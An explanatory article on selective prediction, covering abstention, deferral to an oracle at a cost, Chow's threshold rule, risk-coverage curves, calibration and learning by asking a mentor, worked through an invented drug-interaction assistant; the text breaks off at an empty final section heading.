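# Selective prediction and abstention: deferring to an oracle at a cost, and why web search does not fit the model

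## A model that may decline to answer

Selective prediction is the study of machine learning models that may decline to answer a question when they are likely to get it wrong. An ordinary classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of several categories, returns a category even when it can do little better than guess, whereas a selective classifier can withhold its answer. The idea goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on the trade-off between making errors and rejecting inputs, and for decades researchers called it classification with a reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification", and both names remain in use.

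Abstaining is most useful where mistakes have serious consequences. In the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues found that the most frequent application was medicine, where the model decides the cases it can classify with high confidence and a doctor reviews the rest. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do something similar with a search engine instead of a doctor.

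### Confidence, coverage and selective risk

Consider an assistant that judges whether a patient may take two drugs together. For each pair it answers yes or no. The part that produces the answer is the classifier, $f$. A second part, the selector $g$, decides for each input $x$ whether the answer goes out. Together they make up a selective classifier:

$$(f,g)(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1\\ \text{no answer} & \text{if } g(x)=0\end{cases}$$

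With most selectors, the model gives an answer only if its confidence, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right, reaches a threshold. For many classifiers, the confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the category it ranks highest. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, recounts an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that a confidence threshold is generally worse than the best selector unless the classifier is already the best possible one. They trained the selector alongside the classifier instead. The threshold is still the version to learn first, because its effects are easy to follow.

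Two numbers describe how a selective classifier performs. Coverage is the share of inputs the model answers itself. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $E$ stands for the average over all inputs,

$$\text{coverage}=E[g(x)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{E[\ell\cdot g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

The table below shows this for ten invented drug pairs, ordered from highest to lowest confidence. Each row gives the result of setting the threshold at that row's confidence, so that the assistant answers that case and all the cases above it.

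| Case | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.92 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.75 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.72 | right | 50% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.65 | wrong | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.60 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.55 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.51 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.50 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

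With the threshold at 0.50, the assistant answers all ten cases and gets three wrong. At 0.55, it declines cases 9 and 10, so coverage falls to 80% and selective risk to 25%. At 0.60, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 14%. At 0.72, the assistant answers half the cases and makes no mistakes. Raising the threshold further to 0.90 loses three more right answers and avoids no errors.

Raising the threshold tends to lower the risk, but a single step can raise it. Moving the threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 rejects case 7, which the assistant had right, and the risk rises from one in seven to one in six. This is why *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) says that rejecting more examples *can* lower the selective risk. How reliably it does so depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

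*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways to choose the threshold. The first caps the selective risk and maximises coverage, as *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) does for neural networks; a cap of 15% puts the threshold in the table at 0.60. The second sets a minimum coverage and minimises the risk; a minimum of one half puts the threshold at 0.72. The third, which Chow used in 1970, assigns one loss to a wrong answer and another to a missing answer, and minimises the total. The two losses are hard to compare when they come in different units, as Franc and colleagues point out, but a fee for outside help fits most easily into this version. They also proved that the best strategy has the same form in all three versions: it answers when the expected loss is below some level and abstains when it is above,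 with a random draw at the boundary if necessary.

The confidences in the table add up to 7.00, and seven of the answers are right. A calibrated model would produce this sort of agreement on average. Calibration is a stricter condition, which requires that 85% of all answers given a confidence of 0.85 be right, and likewise at every other level. Ten cases are far too few to check that. A selector that only has to meet a coverage target doesn't need calibration, since squaring every confidence in the table would leave the order of the cases and the last two columns unchanged. But when the selector has to weigh the chance of an error against a price, a confidence of 0.85 has to mean an 85% chance of being right.

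### Abstention, deferral, refusal and novelty

Abstention means giving no answer because the model is likely to be wrong. Deferral means passing the input to another source and using its answer. This source is usually called an oracle, a term also used in active learning for a source that labels examples during training. Here the model consults the oracle after training, on live cases. A perfect oracle is always right, and a noisy one is sometimes wrong. The fee is the known penalty for one consultation, measured in the same units as the penalty for an error.

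The patient gets an answer when the model defers but not when it abstains, yet the two can be mathematically the same. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) compares the quantities that a learning algorithm minimises in each setting. When a model abstains, the algorithm adds a constant penalty. When it defers, the algorithm adds the outside decision-maker's loss on that input, and possibly a fee $c$. If that loss is the same number $\alpha$ on every input, deferral is equivalent to abstention with a constant penalty of $\alpha + c$. For a perfect oracle $\alpha$ is zero, so the penalty is just the fee, and the theory of abstention carries over almost unchanged. Conversely, Mao treats abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant cost.

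Refusing a harmful request looks like abstaining from uncertainty, but the reason is different. If someone asks which two drugs would kill a person without leaving a trace, the assistant may be 99% confident of the answer, but that has no bearing on whether it should give it. A better-informed oracle would not help either. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, nevertheless counts such refusals as abstention. Under its scheme, a model should abstain if the question has no answer, if the model's confidence is too low, or if the question or reply conflicts with human values, and complete failure on any one of these counts is enough. That definition suits someone building a chatbot who cares about its output. The theory of selective prediction uses only the probability of error, so its definition of abstention must be narrower and exclude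 refusals made because a request is harmful.

Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety are less clearly separated inside the models. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. For instance, one prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who does not exist, and another for the number of a real person, which the model should not give out. Each has a near-identical control that the model can answer. The researchers subtracted the model's internal activations on the control from those on the refused prompt and averaged the differences, which gave one direction for each kind of refusal. They did this for three open models and a retrained version of each. At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean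 identical directions.

The overlap was uneven. A simple detector trained on safety refusals also recognised refusals out of ignorance, with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on refusals out of ignorance recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so results may differ for borderline requests. But *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which also covers ambiguous questions, likewise reports that the different grounds for abstaining partly share directions. Training one behaviour can therefore disturb the other. When Son and colleagues trained a model on safety refusals and then on the limits of its knowledge, it became much worse at answering factual questions correctly. Training in the reverse order preserved this ability.

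A model may also decline to answer because the input resembles nothing in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues call this novelty rejection, as opposed to ambiguity rejection, which applies when the model could not recover the right answer even with more data, because the categories overlap or the type of model is too simple. For the assistant, a pair of drugs that harms some patients and spares others with identical records is ambiguous, while a drug that came on the market after training is novel. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) classes selective prediction as ambiguity rejection. The distinction matters in practice because a model can be confident about an input unlike any it was trained on. A decision tree's confidence, for example, reflects how cleanly the training cases in one branch fell into a single category,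 not how close the new case is to them. Catching novel inputs usually takes a separate filter that looks at the input alone. Still, many selectors borrow their scores from methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, on the theory that models err more often far from their training data, as Heng and Soh (2025) note in *Know When to Abstain*.

### A language model with a search engine

A language model produces text piece by piece, using patterns in its training data, and its knowledge is limited to those data. It abstains by writing that it does not know, because it has no separate mechanism for withholding an answer. A benchmark such as *AbstentionBench* (2025) therefore needs a second model to judge which replies count as abstentions.

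A model that can defer to the web first decides whether to search. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, lists recent events and current prices as reasons to search, and established facts and mathematics as cases for answering directly. If the model searches, it writes a query that differs from the user's question. In an example from Google's guide to its Gemini models, the question "Who won the euro 2024?" leads to the query "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The content of the search results is added to the model's input, and the model then answers with citations or searches again. According to OpenAI's documentation, its reasoning models can refine their searches as they read the results. In the terms of selective prediction, the model is both classifier and selector, and the search engine, together with the pages it finds, is the oracle.

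### The drug example and the classical assumptions

Suppose the assistant can now consult such an oracle, and each outcome carries a penalty. A wrong answer has a penalty of 1, which sets the scale, and a right answer has none. Leaving the question unanswered has a penalty of 0.25, because someone else must then look the pair up or the patient must go without one of the drugs. Consulting the oracle has a penalty of 0.10. The assistant's confidence in this case is 0.85, so if that confidence is calibrated, the answer has a 0.15 chance of being wrong.

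The figures are invented, but most of the 0.10 fee has to stand for things other than the price of a search, such as the delay. Anthropic charges 10 dollars per 1,000 searches, or one cent each, plus the cost of processing the returned text. If the fee stood only for that cent, a wrong answer about a patient's drugs would count as a loss of ten cents.

The assistant can answer, abstain or defer, and the classical model turns the choice into arithmetic on these four numbers. It can do so because it takes a good deal about the oracle for granted. Donmez and Carbonell (2008), in *Proactive learning*, drew up a list of this kind for active learning, in order to relax it: the oracle there is infallible, always answers, is the only one available, and either charges nothing or always charges the same. For an assistant that consults an oracle on a live case, the assumptions that matter are these:

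1. **The oracle is right.** Once the assistant has deferred, the chance of an error is zero and the only loss is the fee.
2. **The fee is fixed and known.** A consultation costs 0.10 for every pair of drugs, and the assistant knows this before it asks.
3. **The answer does not depend on how the assistant asks.** The oracle receives the case itself, $x$, and its reply depends on $x$ alone. The assistant decides whether to ask and has no wording to choose.
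4. **Asking reveals nothing.** Nobody learns from the consultation which drugs the patient takes, or that anyone asked, so no cost arises beyond the fee.
5. **The reply cannot harm the asker.** At worst the assistant pays 0.10 and gets back the answer it would have given anyway.

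## The rule for deferring to a perfect oracle

If the oracle is always right and its fee is fixed, the assistant only has to compare two expected losses. Let $p$ be its confidence in its own answer. A wrong answer costs 1, so answering has an expected loss of $1-p$. Deferring costs the fee $c$, whatever the case. The assistant should therefore defer when

$$1-p>c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p<1-c.$$

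This is Chow's rule. In the drug example, answering costs 0.15 and deferring costs 0.10, so the assistant defers. The confidence threshold for answering is 0.90. Without an oracle, the assistant can only answer or leave the question open, which costs 0.25. The threshold is then 0.75, and the assistant would answer this pair itself. When the oracle is available, leaving the question open is never the best choice, because deferring costs less.

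Choosing the option with the smaller loss in each case also gives the lowest total loss, as long as the decision on one pair of drugs doesn't affect the next. This is because the total is just the sum of the losses from each case. The table applies three policies to the ten invented drug pairs from before, treating the confidences as true probabilities.

| Policy | Cases answered | Expected loss from errors | Cost of abstaining or deferring | Total |
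|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 10 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Abstain below 0.75 | 4 | 0.53 | 1.50 | 2.03 |
| Defer below 0.90 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

Under the last policy, the assistant consults the oracle eight times, including five times when its own answer was already right. It cannot identify those five cases in advance, and eight consultations at 0.10 each add up to 0.80, still much less than the loss from the three errors they prevent.

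The rule limits both the assistant's selective risk and how often it defers. The assistant answers only cases where its error probability is at most $c$, so its selective risk cannot exceed the fee. Each deferred case would have had an error probability above $c$, so the share of deferred cases is at most the error rate without an oracle, divided by $c$. For example, an assistant that would get 2% of all pairs wrong on its own, facing a fee of 0.10, defers on at most 20% of them. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) derives this limit on deferral for a choice between two categories.

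The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, wanted the best possible treatment of characters blurred by worn type or by noise in the device. Chow gave a weight to each kind of outcome (errors, rejections and correct readings) and minimised the expected total. If the weights are $w_e$, $w_r$ and $w_c$, the machine should read the character when

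$$p\ \ge\ \frac{w_e-w_r}{w_e-w_c}.$$

With $w_e=1$ and $w_c=0$, the right-hand side is $1-w_r$, the threshold above. Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution and noted that it involves no randomness. According to Franc and colleagues, Chow proved in 1970 that as the cost of rejection rises, the rejection rate can only fall and the error rate can only rise.

### When nobody can name the price

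The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong answer is relative to a consultation. If a wrong answer about a patient's drugs is fifty times as bad as a consultation, instead of ten times, the fee falls to 0.02 on the same scale and the threshold rises to 0.98.

A rough estimate of the fee is often good enough, because the extra expected loss per case is never more than the gap between the estimated fee and the true one. Suppose the assistant assumes a fee of 0.20 when the true fee is 0.10. It makes the wrong choice only on cases whose error probability lies between the two. For example, it answers the pair at 0.85 for an expected loss of 0.15, when it could have deferred for a fee of 0.10. It defers on the pair at 0.60 under either fee.

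Some errors can also be worse than others. Suppose that calling a dangerous pair safe has a loss of 1, while calling a safe pair dangerous has a loss of only 0.2, since the patient just goes without a drug. If the assistant is 85% confident that a pair is safe, it still faces an expected loss of 0.15 and should defer. If it is 85% confident that a pair is dangerous, its expected loss is $0.15\times0.2=0.03$, and it should answer. The assistant should therefore apply the threshold to the expected loss of its best available answer, rather than to its confidence. The results of Franc and colleagues cover this case, because they allow any table of losses for the different errors.

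When the two costs have no common scale, a hospital can instead set a cap on selective risk or a floor on coverage. The best rule is still a threshold on expected loss. To see why for the coverage floor, suppose a selector meets the floor but answers a case with an expected loss of 0.40 while deferring an equally common case with an expected loss of 0.20. Swapping the two lowers the selective risk without changing the coverage. No such swap can improve the best selector, so it must answer the cases with the lowest expected loss first and continue until it reaches the floor.

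For the cap, treat the allowed error rate as a budget. Cases below the cap add to the budget and cases above it use it up. To answer as many cases as possible, the assistant should spend the budget on the cheapest ones first, which again means going in order of expected error. With a cap of 15%, and with each of the ten drug pairs standing for a tenth of all inputs, the account runs like this:

| Case | Expected error | Expected error minus 0.15 | Running total |
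|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.08 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +0.10 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.28 | +0.13 | +0.06 |

The assistant can afford the first four cases. After them 0.07 remains in the budget, and case 5 needs 0.13. It can therefore answer inputs of that kind with probability 7/13, or about 54% of the time, which brings the selective risk to exactly 15%. The threshold lands at a confidence of 0.72. (The earlier table, which counted the errors that actually happened, allowed 0.60 under the same cap, but a selector has to decide before it knows them.)

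With a fixed fee, a case exactly on the threshold costs the same either way, so the assistant can answer it or not. Case 4, at 0.75, is such a case when there is no oracle. With a cap or a floor, a group of tied cases may be too large to answer in full, so the assistant answers a random share of them to meet the constraint exactly. For a floor of 55%, it would always answer the first five cases and answer the sixth half the time. If the scores vary continuously, ties have probability zero and the random draw is unnecessary. A hospital that objects to choosing at random whether the assistant answers a patient's case can also stop at case 4 and accept coverage of 40% instead of about 45%.

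The equivalence is useful because it shows what consultation cost a cap or a floor implies. Under the 15% cap, the assistant gives answers that have a 28% chance of being wrong, so it behaves as though a consultation cost 0.28. If an oracle is available for 0.10, the cap is far too lax, because the assistant answers cases 3 and 4, and some of case 5, when deferring would have a lower expected cost. The implied cost also changes with the mix of cases. If easy pairs become more common, the budget grows and the assistant starts to answer harder pairs. With a known fee $c$, the threshold stays at $1-c$ regardless of the mix.

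### When confidence is not the true probability

Chow assumed that the designer knew how the characters looked and how the noise behaved, so the machine could compute the probability of each reading exactly. A trained model has only an estimate. If that estimate is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, the harm is small, for the same reason as with a misjudged fee. The model chooses wrongly only when the true error probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $c$, and then it loses at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if $c = 0.10$ and the true confidence is 0.88, an assistant that estimates 0.91 will answer, and its expected loss will be 0.02 higher than if it had deferred.

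Large errors in confidence do more harm. With a fee of 0.10, an assistant that reports 0.95 on a group of pairs but is right on 70% of them loses an average of 0.20 more per pair by answering than by deferring, and changing the fee won't reveal the problem. Franc and colleagues call a score proper if it ranks the cases correctly, and they show that such a score suffices for all three versions of the problem if the threshold is set to match. For example, if the score is the square of the calibrated confidence, a fee of 0.10 calls for a threshold of 0.81 instead of 0.90. With a cap or a floor, one can find the threshold by trying several on labelled cases. A fee requires calibrated confidence, at least near the threshold, and estimating that from data is a separate subject.

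### Answering only where every hypothesis agrees

In one setting, a learner can avoid all mistakes without using probabilities. Suppose a pair of drugs is safe up to some dose and harmful above it, but nobody knows the limit. In the training data, 20 mg was safe and 50 mg was harmful. Any limit between 20 and 50 mg fits these data and implies that 10 mg is safe and 60 mg is harmful, but whether 35 mg is safe depends on the limit. A learner that answers at 10 and 60 mg and declines to answer at 35 mg therefore cannot make a mistake.

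El-Yaniv and Wiener made this into a general strategy. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses $F$ that includes the true one, and discards every hypothesis that gets a training example wrong. On a new input, it answers only if all the remaining hypotheses agree. The true hypothesis is always among them, so the answer is certain to be right, whatever the distribution of inputs. This is a stronger guarantee than a low selective risk on average.

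No other learner with the same guarantee can answer more often. To do so, it would have to answer on some input where two surviving hypotheses disagree. Both fit all the data, so either could be true, and the answer would be wrong under at least one of them. The learner would therefore not have the guarantee.

The price is coverage. For a finite set of hypotheses and $m$ training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the examples,

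$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1}{m}\left(\ln 2\cdot\min\{|F|,|X|\}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $|F|$ is the number of hypotheses and $|X|$ the number of possible inputs. With 100 hypotheses, many more possible inputs, 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the learner answers at least 93% of cases. With only 100 examples the guarantee falls to 28%. The number of hypotheses enters in full, whereas for an ordinary learner that answers everything, the bound on the error rate grows only with its logarithm. In the example with 1,000 examples, such a learner has an error rate below 1%.

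Whether certainty is worth deferring for then depends on the cost of each consultation. At 0.10, deferring on 7.2% of cases costs about 0.007 per case, roughly the same as an error rate of just under 0.8%, so the two guarantees are nearly equal. At higher consultation costs, the learner that always answers has the better guarantee.

With an infinite set of hypotheses, coverage may be zero. In an example by El-Yaniv and Wiener, the hypotheses are straight lines that separate two classes of points in the plane. The inputs lie on two facing arcs, and the true line passes between them. After any number of examples, the region where all the surviving lines agree on one class is confined to a polygon with its corners on the arc. A new point on the arc falls outside that polygon with probability one, and some surviving line puts it in the wrong class. The learner therefore abstains forever, although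 the problem looks easy and the data contain no errors.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that the learner does achieve guaranteed coverage with straight-line classifiers when the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. The learner can also test whether the surviving classifiers agree on a new point without listing all of them, which would be impossible because there are infinitely many. It adds the point to the training data, first with one label and then with the other, and checks each time whether a line can still separate the classes. If a line can separate them in both cases, the survivors disagree and the learner abstains.

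The weak point is the assumption that one hypothesis fits the world perfectly. A single mislabelled example can eliminate the true hypothesis, and the remaining ones may then agree on a wrong answer. With drug interactions, two patients with identical records may react differently, so no hypothesis fits perfectly. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, therefore aimed only to match the best hypothesis in the set on the cases the learner answers. Under a condition on how the errors are distributed, their learner does this, and the region where it abstains shrinks as the data grow. But the best hypothesis may be wrong quite often, and the exact procedure is so hard to compute that they had to approximate it.

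### Deferring as a source of training data

Chow's rule treats each case separately, so it ignores the value of learning from past cases. An assistant that handles thousands of cases learns the right answer to a case it was unsure of when it defers, but it may never find out whether it was right when it answers by itself. An overconfident assistant that follows Chow's rule can therefore stay overconfident, because it does not consult the oracle on the cases that would expose its overconfidence.

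Gangrade, Kag and colleagues analysed this situation in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021). Their example is a small device, such as a smart speaker, that can pass hard requests to an accurate model on a server. The device receives the true label only when it passes a request on. They call this step abstention, but in the terms used here it is deferral to a perfect oracle. They charge no fee for deferring and count mistakes and deferrals separately. From a fixed set of $N$ selective classifiers, they take those that, in hindsight, make no mistakes, and compare the device with the one that defers least.

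Their simplest algorithm resembles the agreement strategy. The device keeps every classifier with no observed errors. If all of them give the same output on a new case, whether an answer or a deferral, the device does the same. If they differ, it defers with probability $q$. When it defers, it receives the label and discards any classifier that got the case wrong. When it does not defer, it picks one of the proposed answers and receives no label.

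Each time a bad classifier errs on a disputed case, the device has a chance of $q$ of catching it, so a bad classifier survives for about $1/q$ errors. With $N$ classifiers, the device makes roughly $N/q$ mistakes. Over $T$ cases, the coin causes at most about $qT$ unnecessary deferrals. Setting $q=\sqrt{N/T}$ makes both quantities about $\sqrt{NT}$, so their share of all cases approaches zero as $T$ grows. This holds even if an adversary picks each case after seeing all the device's past actions.

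The proven bounds are much weaker than their growth rates suggest. With 100 classifiers and a million cases, $q$ is 0.01 and the coin adds about 10,000 deferrals. The growth rate for mistakes also gives 10,000, but the bound that holds with 95% probability is about 75 times larger. That allows 750,000 mistakes in a million cases, which guarantees very little. If the cases come from one fixed distribution, another version of the algorithm replaces $N$ with its logarithm. No algorithm can avoid the trade-off between mistakes and excess deferrals. Gangrade and colleagues proved that the product of the two bounds must grow at least in proportion to $T$, so making one much smaller requires making the other larger.

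The standard of comparison is also a problem. The set always includes a classifier that defers on everything, so at least one classifier makes no mistakes. If every other classifier errs at least once, this useless one becomes the standard, and a device that never answers meets it. In experiments on a set of photographs and a set of gas-sensor readings, none of the 600 classifiers that Gangrade and colleagues trained was free of errors, so they had to let the algorithm keep classifiers with a small error rate, a change that their theorems don't cover. With this change, excess deferrals stayed near or below zero, and excess mistakes, as a share of all cases, stayed within the range they expected from the theory.

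A learner may instead see the label only when it answers, as in a 2018 study by Cortes and others that Gangrade and colleagues contrast with their own work. An assistant would be in that position if it later heard how a patient fared after following its advice, but heard nothing about the questions it did not answer. Deferring then gives the learner no labels, so collecting data is no longer a reason to defer more often than Chow's rule recommends.

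### Errors that cannot be undone

All these guarantees tolerate mistakes as long as they become rare, which is not enough when one mistake can kill the patient. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum of losses with the agent's chance of getting through all $T$ steps without catastrophe. This chance is the product of the probabilities that the agent's action at each step avoids catastrophe. With a 1% risk per step, the agent has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps.

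The agent never observes the risks and can only ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the present situation. The mentor serves as the oracle but doesn't have to be perfect, because the agent's regret is how far its chance of survival falls below the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to go to zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of steps.

In general that is impossible. They proved that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help goes to zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning that the mentor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help in any other. An agent that asks too rarely gets no advice about most sections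 and has to guess in them. With 10,000 sections and a million steps, a wrong guess might carry an average risk of only 0.000025, but half a million wrong guesses would leave the agent with about a four in a million chance of survival.

The positive result needs two assumptions. The first is that advice carries over between similar situations. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action there, then for some constant $L$

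$$|\mu(x,\pi(x))-\mu(x,\pi(x'))|\ \le\ L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

In words, following the advice for $x'$ in situation $x$ adds a risk no greater than $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies simple enough to learn from examples. The set has to meet a stricter standard of simplicity if an adversary may choose the situations one by one than if they come from distributions that don't concentrate on a few points.

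Under these assumptions, an agent can follow an ordinary learning algorithm most of the time, ask the mentor at random occasionally, and always ask when the mentor has never recommended the agent's intended action in a similar enough situation. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each mistake. Unfamiliarity triggers these latter questions, rather than low confidence as in Chow's rule.

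How fast the agent becomes both safe and independent depends on $n$, the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Over a million steps, this gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions with one feature, and a regret of about 0.52 and 720,000 questions with ten. The theorem shows that such an agent can exist, but it doesn't make the agent practical for patient records, which have far more than ten features.

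An agent's choices may also affect what it can achieve later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent on its own can only find out which is which by trying one, and it can't undo that choice. Some earlier definitions of regret would count an agent that chose badly as a success, because they compare it only with what was still possible afterwards. Plaut and colleagues instead compare it with a mentor who started from the same place and made their own choices.

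By this measure, an early irreversible error adds to the agent's regret at every remaining step, so total regret grows in proportion to $T$ unless such errors become ever less likely. The 2025 paper proves that an agent with a mentor can keep both its total regret and its number of questions growing more slowly than $T$, even with infinitely many possible situations. The result still requires advice to carry over between similar situations, and the regret bound grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, with the number of features $n$ again in the exponent.

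## How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

A deployed model compares an estimated confidence with Chow's threshold, and the estimate can be wrong in two ways. It may put cases in the wrong order, giving some wrong answers more confidence than right ones, or it may order them correctly but assign inaccurate values. A model can have either fault alone, and fixing one often doesn't fix the other.

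### The risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. The area under it is the average of these risks, so a smaller area is better. The table gives the curve for the ten invented drug pairs and the curve for perfect ordering, in which the assistant's seven right answers all have higher confidence than its three wrong ones.

| Coverage | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ordering | Difference |
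|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 14.3% | 0% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 0% |
| 100% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Average of the ten levels | 10.8% | 6.5% | 4.3% |

The area is 0.108. If confidence were unrelated to being right, the expected risk would be 30% at every coverage and the area would be 0.30. Perfect ordering still leaves an area of 0.065, because an assistant with three wrong answers has to give some of them at high coverage. The excess area, 0.108 − 0.065 = 0.043, is a fairer measure of the ordering than the area itself, which also shrinks when the assistant becomes more accurate. Rabanser's thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) warns that many comparisons between selectors mix up better ordering with higher accuracy.

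The area also weights errors very unevenly. With ten cases, an error on the most confident case adds 0.29 to the area, and one on the least confident adds 0.01. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub et al., 2024) proposes counting wrong answers as a share of all inputs instead of answered inputs. The same two errors then add 0.10 and 0.01. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores, the new measure substantially changed the rankings on five of the six data sets.

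Real curves have the same general shape as the invented one. In the thesis, a neural network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories is right on 77.0% of the photographs it answers at full coverage, 93.4% at half coverage and 98.1% at 10% coverage. If it ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it would make no errors at any coverage up to 77%.

### Good ranking with bad calibration, and the reverse

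Suppose a fault in the assistant halves every confidence, so that 0.95 becomes 0.475 and 0.50 becomes 0.25. Like squaring the confidences, this keeps the order of the cases, so the curve and its area don't change. But no case reaches 0.90, the threshold for a fee of 0.10, so the assistant defers on all ten pairs. Its loss is 1.00, compared with an expected loss of 0.93 before. Without an oracle, it leaves all ten questions open, and its loss rises from 2.03 to 2.50.

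Overconfidence can lead to a larger loss. If the assistant ranked the same ten cases in the same order but gave them confidence scores from 0.91 to 0.99, it would answer all of them and its expected loss would be 3.00. The area under the curve would still be 0.108, because it depends only on the order.

An assistant that reports 0.70 for every pair and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It has to treat all pairs alike, so it defers on everything when the fee is 0.10 and answers everything when the fee is 0.40. The usual measure of calibration, the expected calibration error, sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages these distances. This assistant would get a perfect score of zero. The assistant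 with the halved confidences would have an error of 0.35, measured with a single bin.

Training can still improve both properties together. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) describes classifiers trained to minimise a modified version of the area under the risk–coverage curve, and their calibration improved as well.

### How a threshold gets a guarantee

A hospital that caps the selective risk can set the threshold on labelled cases, but a low error rate on a few cases may be luck. At a threshold of 0.72, the assistant answers five of the ten drug pairs and gets all five right. An assistant with a true selective risk of 45% would also get all five right about one time in twenty.

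To allow for luck, one can ask how high the true risk could be before the observed number of errors became implausibly small. Suppose the model answers $n$ held-out cases, which played no part in its training, and gets $k$ of them wrong. The upper bound $b$ on its risk is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true risk is $b$. With $\delta=0.05$, the true risk exceeds the bound in at most 5% of random samples. Even with no errors, the bound falls below 10% only after 29 answers, and below 1% only after 299.

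The bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the most convenient one raises the chance that its bound fails. Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* therefore limits the number of tries and makes the bound stricter for each. The algorithm ranks the $m$ held-out cases by confidence, sets the threshold at the middle case and computes the bound. If the bound is below the target risk, the algorithm lowers the threshold to answer more cases; otherwise it raises the threshold. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about $\log_2 m$ steps. The bound at each step is allowed a failure probability of $\delta$ divided by the number of steps. With 5,000 cases and $\delta=0.001$, there are 13 steps and the allowed probability is 0.000077 per step, which widens the margin above the observed error rate by roughly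 a fifth.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the method on photographs in ten categories, with a network that gets about 6.5% of them wrong when it answers everything. They set the thresholds on about 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000. For a target risk of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% wrong. The test risk stayed below the bound for all six targets. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they counted an answer as right if the true category was among the network's top five. By that measure, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% when the network answered almost 60% of the images.

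Those guarantees hold with a probability of 99.9%, which is the chance that the held-out sample was not misleading, not the network's confidence in any one answer. The method works with any confidence score, but a poor one reduces coverage or leaves the bound far above the target. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the network's highest category probability with a score based on how much its output varied when they switched off random parts of it. At 60% coverage, the top answer was wrong about 10% of the time with the highest-probability score and more than 20% of the time with the variation score.

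### Groups that an average hides

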